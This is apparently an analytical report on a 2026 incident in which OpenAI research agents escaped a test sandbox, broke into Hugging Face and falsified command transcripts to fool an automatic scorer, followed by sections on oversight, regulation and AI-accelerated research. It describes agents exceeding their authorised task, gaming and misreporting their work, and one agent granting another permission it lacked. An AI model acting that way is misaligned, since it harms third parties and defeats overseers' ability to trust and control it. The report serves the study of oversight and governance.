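OpenAI took weeks to recognize the problem after its staff first saw it, because the people who could respond did not understand it. In late May, a team knew about forbidden messages and internet access, but the leaders of the July response did not understand what the team had seen. On 27 June, responders knew about the message board and could have stopped the run, but did not think stopping it was necessary. On 5 July, responders took the matter seriously, but their leaders did not know the history and so treated it as a security flaw.

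These are mostly organisational failures. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it could take several specialist teams. A firm usually knows which department should handle an intrusion, but here the intruder was a test subject, so the same facts could look like a network fault to one team and a badly designed exercise to another.

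Stopping the run on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, would not necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI halted the activity on 5 July and then resumed testing with the same model. To prevent the attack, someone would have had to conclude that the model itself was unsafe to run in that environment.

There were technical failures too. OpenAI already had programs that look for signs of misconduct in a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works out what to do, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly that they were exceeding their task. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would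 catch other kinds.

METR found that the agents had falsified about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so that they showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases it noticed were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. The agents made no comparable effort to disguise their chains of thought, so a monitor that reads those would have worked well in July, but some future models may disguise theirs.

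### Human reviewers and machine-speed activity

Assigning more people to watch the agents would not have been a simple solution. The agents posted more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, but a person reading one every ten seconds without a break would get through only 360. Reviewing the actions Hugging Face recorded on 11 July alone, at 30 seconds each, would take one person eight full working days.

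*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, discusses the wider problem of reviewers losing attention as agents do more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and describes how it develops. Reviewers come to trust outputs that are usually right and stop forming their own view of the task. If a system also asks for approval repeatedly, they start to approve by reflex. They may then stop engaging with the work altogether and eventually lose the knowledge needed to judge it. None of this is visible from outside until something goes wrong, because tired and attentive reviewers both click "approve".

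Knight Capital's staff had a similar problem with volume and relevance when they overlooked the error emails before the firm's failure. But the evidence about AI agents is still thin. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on human oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks in controlled studies, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work.

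No one at OpenAI was reading the agents' messages as they appeared in July, so fatigue does not explain the company's failure. But fatigue does limit what OpenAI could gain by adding reviewers now. The outside investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI's offices, and even they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. A more realistic arrangement is the X-29's, in which a fast automatic system works continuously and a person makes the few decisions that need judgement.

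### Pauses, new rules and a shelved model

OpenAI responded strongly in the following weeks. It locked away the research model's weights, stopped all work on models derived from it, and cut its research systems off from most of the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while some other research was slowly resuming. The company reported significant costs and delays. The pause could become an overcorrection if it continued long after the danger had passed, but OpenAI could end it at any time, and by late August it had not finished the repairs.

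The most important change for the loop delay is that OpenAI now expects responders to the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish, within 30 minutes of the page, that the alarm is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a clear reason to stop it, but under the new rule the same uncertainty would lead responders to pause it. OpenAI also now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying behaviour, and is working on a pre-set halt that would end a test automatically if nobody answered.

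If OpenAI meets both targets, it will respond to a serious alert within about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took eleven and a half hours to go from obtaining their first Hugging Face secrets to running their own commands on its servers. But the targets measure time from when a monitor detects a problem, and in July detection failed.

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Reuters, reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI made this correction before the model could harm any customer. It also gave up a planned launch, which is some evidence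 that its caution lasted beyond the first weeks of bad publicity.

### What the outside reviewers examined

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had unusual access, including unedited transcripts, and METR took no payment for the work beyond free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from their report. Their remit did not include the events in May, the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards or its handling of the incident. Their report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did, but the public depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why its staff reacted slowly. Forlini adds that OpenAI's own report omitted the instructions the company had given the agents.

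The United Nations' new 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now occurred together outside a laboratory experiment. The conditions are that an AI system has a misaligned goal, is able to pursue it, and is in surroundings that allow it to.

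The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected security and safeguards that lag behind the models. It is more worried that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. A faster response may not be enough against such agents, because they might understand a safeguard and plan around it. The panel finds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control agents today, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

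Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel's account turns a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery. They would rely more on corporate liability, an established remedy. The events of 27 June support them, because people at OpenAI had enough information to stop the run and a different policy would have made them stop it. But the recurrence on 8 July supports the panel, because a competent repair of the known flaw did not stop agents that were looking for other flaws. A company facing heavy liability would have more reason to deal with both problems.

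### Whether the correction worked

Defenders of self-correction can make a good case from this incident. Hugging Face detected a new kind of attack, ended it in less than three days and told the public within the week. It found no tampering with its public models, which many other developers build on, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI then accepted responsibility, paid for expensive repairs and let outsiders examine some of its records, all without a new law. The worst permanent loss was the confidentiality of the private code and data that the agents had copied.

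The opposing view is that the harm stayed small because the agents' aims were narrow. They were trying to pass a test, and they broke into Hugging Face only to look for clues about the test's scorer. They were also conspicuous. They crashed one of OpenAI's services, made thousands of failed attempts on Hugging Face, and kept attacking OpenAI until they set off an alert. Agents aiming to cause damage or stay hidden from people could have used the same access very differently during the eleven days before OpenAI noticed.

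The agents' own restraint was unreliable. OpenAI found that some agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part, and that a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But METR counted 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off, and over 90% of them joined in, even though agents recognised that it was outside their task. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised step until another agent posted permission that it had no authority to give.

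METR's investigation did not cover whether agents like these would do something much worse in other circumstances, so the argument from narrow aims remains partly conjecture. The argument is convincing for OpenAI's part in the correction, since nothing the company did limited the harm to Hugging Face, but it is weaker for Hugging Face's part. Hugging Face found the intrusion by its own means and would have had a lead pointing to OpenAI even without the alert of 19 July.

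Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The next victim may also be less well prepared. Hugging Face had AI to sort its alerts, specialists who understood AI agents, and computers that could run its own model when commercial models refused to help. A hospital hit by the same attack on a Saturday morning would probably have needed more than 60 hours to end it.

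## Laws and outside supervision of AI developers

Hugging Face and OpenAI dealt with the July attack themselves, over days and weeks. Legislators usually take years to act, so legislation is the slowest process that might correct AI. But a law applies to every developer in its territory, including companies that would ignore an outside evaluator or an angry customer.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

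The EU's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force. It bans a few uses, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applications, and has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, the kind behind chatbots. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current implementation dates, and *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the privacy think tank FPF, adds the last one.

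| Date | What begins | Time since proposal | Date before the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act becomes law | 3 years 3 months | Same |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses | 3 years 9 months | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties | 5 years 3 months | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | 5 years 7 months | New |
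| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses | 6 years 7 months | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 7 years 3 months | 2 August 2027 |
| 31 December 2030 | Compliance of AI in certain large EU databases | 9 years 8 months | Same |

When the Commission made its proposal, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-3. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, while legislators were still negotiating. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, five days after the duties for general-purpose models began, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. OpenAI has released three new numbered generations since the proposal, and most of the high-risk duties will not apply for another year.

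OpenAI picks its own version numbers, so that count is rough. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, report a steadier measure: the computing power used to train AI models, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, it grew roughly 90- to 200-fold between the proposal and the law. Harm does not necessarily grow in step with computing power, but the technology changed greatly while legislators were working out how to regulate it.

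The Commission also could not penalise developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks before that date. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, and can demand that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The EU moved much faster to postpone the high-risk duties. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members adopted the final text on 16 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun.

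That amendment took 250 days, compared with 1,198 for the original Act. A harm that doubled every year would become 1.6 times as large in 250 days and almost ten times as large in 1,198. The comparison favors the amendment, which was far narrower and had a fixed deadline. Still, legislators also used the amendment to add the ban on sexual images, which took effect 338 days after X launched Grok's photo-editing feature. The EU can apparently pass an urgent rule in under a year if a suitable bill is already under consideration.

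### When the reporting clocks start

Incident reports are meant to let officials learn of a danger much sooner than they would through an investigation. The EU, California and New York all set deadlines for filing them.

| Rules | In force | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
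| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovers the incident, or discovers that risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so; for the 24 hours, discovers that risk |

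The EU's code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Developers that do not sign must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act itself. The two state laws apply to *frontier models*, which they define as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, bringing it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, and annual independent audits from 2028.

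All these reporting periods start after an incident is detected. OpenAI learned of its connection to the July attack on 20 July. If every rule had applied, its report would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. Hugging Face had ended the attack on 13 July, so even an immediate report from OpenAI would have come a week too late to help.

A short deadline that runs from discovery can also discourage a developer from looking closely at an odd signal, since an investigation might start the clock. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) partly addresses this by starting the 72 hours when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. An official could later argue that OpenAI's staff had such facts on 27 June, even though nobody had drawn the right conclusion. This gives companies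 a reason to connect what different teams know, but it doesn't help a team recognise a problem it does not understand.

The July attack might not have counted as an incident under the state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, bodily injury or the harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents falsified records of their commands, but they did so to fool an automatic scorer, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the fourth kind applies.

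Other provisions may do more to speed up detection. California requires large developers to summarise, normally every three months, their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The EU's code asks developers to look for patterns in near misses. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains the Commission's reasoning that companies have to record early signs before they know of an incident, because by the time they do, those signs are often scattered or overwritten. OpenAI's staff had seen signs in May and June, and weeks might have been saved if an employee could have taken them straight to senior managers.

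California's emergency office and New York's new AI office must review the reports they receive, but neither law lets them halt a model in response to one. Both states exempt the reports from public-records laws, so customers and journalists may never see them. New York will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2028.

The oversight offices are also small. New York's office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". In November, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general was setting up a separate enforcement team.

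### What Washington did in 2026

US federal policy has reversed twice in three years. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets developers submit models for government review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land (2026) notes that this closely resembles the scheme he had abolished, except that the old one was compulsory. Newsday (2026) adds that Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead.

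The first reversal followed the election of a president who wanted less regulation. Delayed information had little to do with it, although the pattern looks like a corrector swinging between too much correction and too little. The second reversal was a response to events. It began with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and took about two months.

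| Date | Federal action | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2026 | Review of models before release | Voluntary |
| June | Export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | Binding |
| Summer onwards | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI | Binding demands for evidence |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| 31 December | Deadline for companies to form safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary |
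| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls due | Voluntary |

The export controls were the strongest action on the list, and the Center for American Progress calls them unprecedented. They forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from public access. The government adapted a power it already had, so Congress did not have to pass a new law.

The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord covers more than its title suggests. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the year-end deadline. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have little to audit against except each company's own rules.

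The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, which it had the power to act against long before modern AI. That power could give the voluntary accord some legal force, because a company that publicly promised an audit and skipped it might be charged with deceiving its customers. But this kind of inquiry examines what a company has already done, and the FTC has not announced a result.

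### Evaluators inside the companies

A resident inspector could notice a problem sooner than an official who waits for a report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

Anthropic did this within about five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the July attack, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

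OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither company has said that an evaluator may stop a training run or a release. Evaluators can question staff, warn managers and eventually tell the public, but the company still decides what to do.

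Even so, the arrangement could help detect problems much sooner. METR's earlier investigators visited only briefly, after the attack. A resident evaluator might have heard in late May that agents had reached the internet, and would have had no schedule to protect when deciding whether that mattered. But six people cannot watch everything at a company the size of Anthropic, and at OpenAI a problem could arise outside every evaluator's agreed scope.

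### Who can stop a model, and whether there is time to check it

*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, argues that access of this kind falls short of control. It defines control as belonging to identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and interrupt an action "while intervention can still alter the outcome", and who are accountable if they fail to. The paper classes a working off switch as *technical control* only, because *institutional control* also requires someone with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use it. It argues that companies can currently build AI and evaluators can check it, but that governments are the only bodies outside the companies that can stop anything, and only within their own borders.

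The paper's comparison with banking is useful because Anthropic had made the same one. A bank supervisor is not paid at the bank's discretion and can move from asking questions to giving orders and, ultimately, freezing a product. The paper proposes similar supervisors for AI companies, paid from a common fund. They could block training runs above a set amount of computing power, releases above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a *sandbox*, a sealed test environment.

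Giving a supervisor legal powers may not be enough, because it may not use them all. Before Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but not the strongest. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, so lasting supervision will probably need a law, according to a paper with four authors. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

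Their most original proposal concerns time. For each new generation of model, a company would publish two numbers:

- *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release.
- *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose content was fixed in advance.

Suppose a developer takes five months to build each model, and a single team takes eight months to review it. The first model is ready in month 5, and its review ends in month 13. The second model is ready in month 10, but its review can't start until month 13 and ends in month 21, eleven months after the model was ready. This delay grows by three months with each later model. Hiring more teams would stop the backlog from growing, but every review would still end after the next model was finished. The findings could influence the next model only if reviews were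 faster or development paused.

The paper calls unresolved findings that pass from one generation to the next *review debt*. Each company would commit in advance to what must be complete before its next major step. The paper does not treat equal times as a safety limit, because a review's length is not a reliable measure of its quality. Companies could manipulate the readings by starting one clock late or narrowing the review, so a supervisor would eventually have to keep both clocks. Publishing the readings would still take little effort, and any company could begin alone.

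### Measuring governance lag

A paper from April 2026 offers a way to time governments as well as companies. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, writes about robots run by general AI models and their effects on workers. Liu divides the lag into three parts and suggests how to measure each one:

- *Observational lag* is the time until the use of robots and its effects on people's tasks become reliably visible. The share of robots covered by reporting matters as well as the speed of the reports.
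- *Institutional lag* runs from a verified signal to a substantive response.
- *Distributive lag* runs from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of help for the people affected.

Observational lag corresponds roughly to detection delay, and institutional lag covers the decision and the start of the action. Distributive lag has no counterpart in a fire or a market crash, where the main task is to stop the harm. A worker who lost hours to robots two years ago needs compensation even if the robots are removed.

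Liu's most useful contribution is a test of when a government's response ends the institutional lag. The government must change an enforceable obligation, open a formal review, activate a funded programme or deliver material help. Statements and preliminary consultations don't count. By that test, the FTC's inquiry ends the lag, but the White House accord does not unless someone can enforce it. However, a regulator can meet the test before its investigation produces any results. Ofcom would have ended its lag over Grok when it opened a formal investigation in January, although it had made no findings by October. Anyone using these measures should also record when the harm fell.

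The robot case is mostly a forecast. Liu acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of how widely such robots are used, and that cost, safety certification and the need to redesign workplaces may slow their adoption. Industrial robots are common, but official counts do not show which tasks they have taken over. Employment statistics would also not show the change if a warehouse kept the same number of workers but their jobs changed completely.

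### The case for slow rules, and what can be prepared

Quick legislation would have drawbacks too. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. The long negotiations gave legislators time to add them, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Had the EU passed the original text within a year, the law would have had no specific rules for some of the decade's most important AI products.

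The postponement of the high-risk duties is further evidence, because legislators had fixed the dates before anyone had written the technical standards, and changing the dates took another act of legislation. Kolt and colleagues note that the Act is difficult to amend, although officials can update some parts without reopening the whole law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, similarly defends the American states' focus on transparency, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A rule that makes companies disclose what they do is less likely to be badly wrong than one that tells them how to build a model.

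Waiting can use up the chance to act. Liu cites the *Collingridge dilemma*, from David Collingridge's 1980 book, which says that a technology is easiest to change before people know its effects and hard to change by the time they do. Kolt and colleagues go further, arguing that when harms spread, early action on poor information may work where later action on good information fails, as with a lockdown imposed before a disease is widespread.

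Governments can avoid part of this dilemma by making the slow decisions in advance. Stock exchanges do this when they set how far prices must fall before trading halts. A legislature could spend two years deciding who may suspend an AI system, on what evidence, for how long and with what right of appeal, so that the official in charge could act within hours. An automatic expiry date would address much of the worry about rules that are hard to undo. For warehouses, Liu suggests that officials start a review if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. Liu chose those numbers as an illustration, and nobody has tested them.

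The hard part is finding a legal trigger that is both measurable and meaningful. The EU and the states use computing power to decide which developers their rules cover because it is easy to count. The EU's threshold for the most demanding duties is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. If the computing power behind leading models grows four to five times a year, a typical one would go from the EU's threshold to California's in about a year and a half, so legislators who set a fixed number have to keep revising it. As *Who Can Say No?* puts it, rules "do not eliminate discretion" but move it to whoever defines and checks the trigger.

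Some triggers require less judgement. Network equipment can record when an agent reaches the internet from a sealed test, so a rule that suspended testing at that point would not require anyone to determine the agent's motives. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet this way on 26 May, 46 days before they took anything from Hugging Face. The rule would also have needed a condition for restarting the tests, because the agents escaped again soon after the July repair.

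## AI that speeds up its own development

Legislators who set a computing-power threshold have to guess how far AI will advance before they can revise the threshold. That guess is getting harder because AI now does much of the work of building AI. The limits derived earlier on how long a correction can be delayed assume that harm grows at a constant rate. If each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, that rate rises, and a loop delay that is short enough today may be too long next year.

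### A growth rate that rises

A simple equation for this is

x'(t) = a·x(t)^(1+ε)

where x is the capability of AI, not the amount of harm. Dividing both sides by x shows that capability grows at a rate of a·x^ε. If ε is zero, the rate is always a, and capability doubles at regular intervals. If ε is above zero, the rate rises with capability. If ε is below zero, the rate falls, because each advance makes the next one harder.

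For ε above zero, integrating from a starting capability x₀ gives x^(−ε) = x₀^(−ε) − ε·a·t. The right-hand side reaches zero, and x becomes infinite, at

t* = 1/(ε·a·x₀^ε)

The equation reaches infinity at a finite date, t*, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. With ε = 0.5, each takes about 71% as long as the previous one, so any number of doublings can occur before t*. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit must stop the equation from holding before that date.

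At time t, the growth rate is 1/(ε·(t* − t)). A corrector who responds only to the latest observation needs the growth rate times the loop delay to stay below 1. If the delay is fixed at τ, the product exceeds 1 once less than τ/ε remains before t*.

Suppose ε = 0.5, x₀ = 1, the loop delay is one year, and a is 0.693 per year, a rate that would double capability in a year if it stayed constant. Then t* is about 2.9 years, and the correction fails the test after about 0.9 years, when two years remain.

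| Years | Capability if ε = 0.5 | Growth × delay | Capability if ε = 0 | Growth × delay | Capability if ε = −0.5 | Growth × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.06 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 2.26 | 4 | 0.69 | 2.9 | 0.41 |
| 2.5 | 56 | 5.19 | 5.7 | 0.69 | 3.5 | 0.37 |

When the correction first fails, capability is only about 13% higher than it would be under steady growth, so an observer could easily miss the difference. If ε is below zero, the test gets easier every year, so an unchanged corrector becomes safer over time.

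A shorter delay postpones the failure but does not prevent it. Correction fails after 1.9 years with a six-month delay, and after 2.7 years with a five-week delay. A corrector who predicts the AI's capability can tolerate a longer delay, but has to estimate ε as well as the current growth rate. After 18 months, a corrector who assumes that the current rate will continue will predict a capability of 18 a year later, but the actual capability will be 56.

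### From capability to harm

A model does not hurt anyone just by getting better at proving theorems. For greater capability to lead to harm, there must also be a system with faulty goals or a person with bad ones, access to something they can damage, and defences that improve more slowly than the AI does.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the last condition as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. They point out that control may still hold as the gap widens, if the safeguards had plenty of margin, and may be inadequate even if the gap stays constant. They also note that there is no agreed unit for measuring either AI's capabilities or people's control.

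If harm is proportional to capability, it grows at the same rate, and the test above applies directly. If harm rises with the square of capability, it grows twice as fast, which halves the longest tolerable delay. But if a firm gives its models access to very little, harm may hardly grow.

A model capable of helping to build its successor can cause harm even if it is never released to the public, because it can pass on its flaws. If a laboratory takes a year to discover a flaw and produces one generation a year, the flaw reaches one successor. At three generations a year, it reaches three, and each may have helped to design the tests for the next.

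### Whether AI research is accelerating

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how far the company's own research depends on AI. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

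The gains are largest when the AI is given a goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Models are weaker at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked various models for a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

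The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

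METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgement.

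Reasoning training is a plausible rival explanation for Anthropic's speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also places an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures shows none.

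The value of ε depends on which of these explanations is correct. A better training method raises the growth rate once, while self-improvement with ε above zero keeps raising it. Comparing the pace of progress before and after a single date cannot distinguish the two.

OpenAI's data raise the same question. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the training that turns it into a useful assistant. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of this measure. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

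However, the LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that ordinary human research could explain the jump, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated ideas and spare computing power within a few months. The measurement also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the researcher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test data.

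Loss departs from its trend, but two broader capability indexes do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Capability has no natural unit, so the estimate of ε depends on the measure chosen.

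In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI development, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

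Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. The situation may have changed in the meantime, or he may have been using the term loosely for any help from AI. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, although a company's own index may also be slow to reflect a change.

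The evidence makes it likely that AI is already speeding up research at at least one leading laboratory, but it does not establish that the growth rate will keep rising as models improve.

### Bottlenecks and forecasts

Whether it keeps rising depends on a chain of effects that Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three stages. More capable AI does more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks METR's findings suggest the first stage is much stronger than he had believed.

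Computing power matters in the second stage, when researchers must test their ideas by training models. A laboratory with ten times as many ideas but the same computers can't run ten times as many experiments. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps. This speed-up doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power limits the gain to several times today's pace. Some new methods may also emerge only in larger models, so researchers couldn't discover them without more computers.

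The third stage depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a doubling of capability lets a laboratory do research twice as fast. If the next doubling takes three times as much research, it will take 1.5 times as long, and ε is below zero. If it takes only 1.5 times as much research, it will take 0.75 times as long, and ε is above zero. Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely, but that it "could still go either way."

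Anthropic compares the problem to *Amdahl's law*, a rule in computing that the speed of a whole process is limited by the parts that have not sped up. If AI does 80% of a project a hundred times faster but the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole project goes 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. It says shortages of energy and chips could also slow progress, but it does not expect progress to stall soon. METR likewise found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

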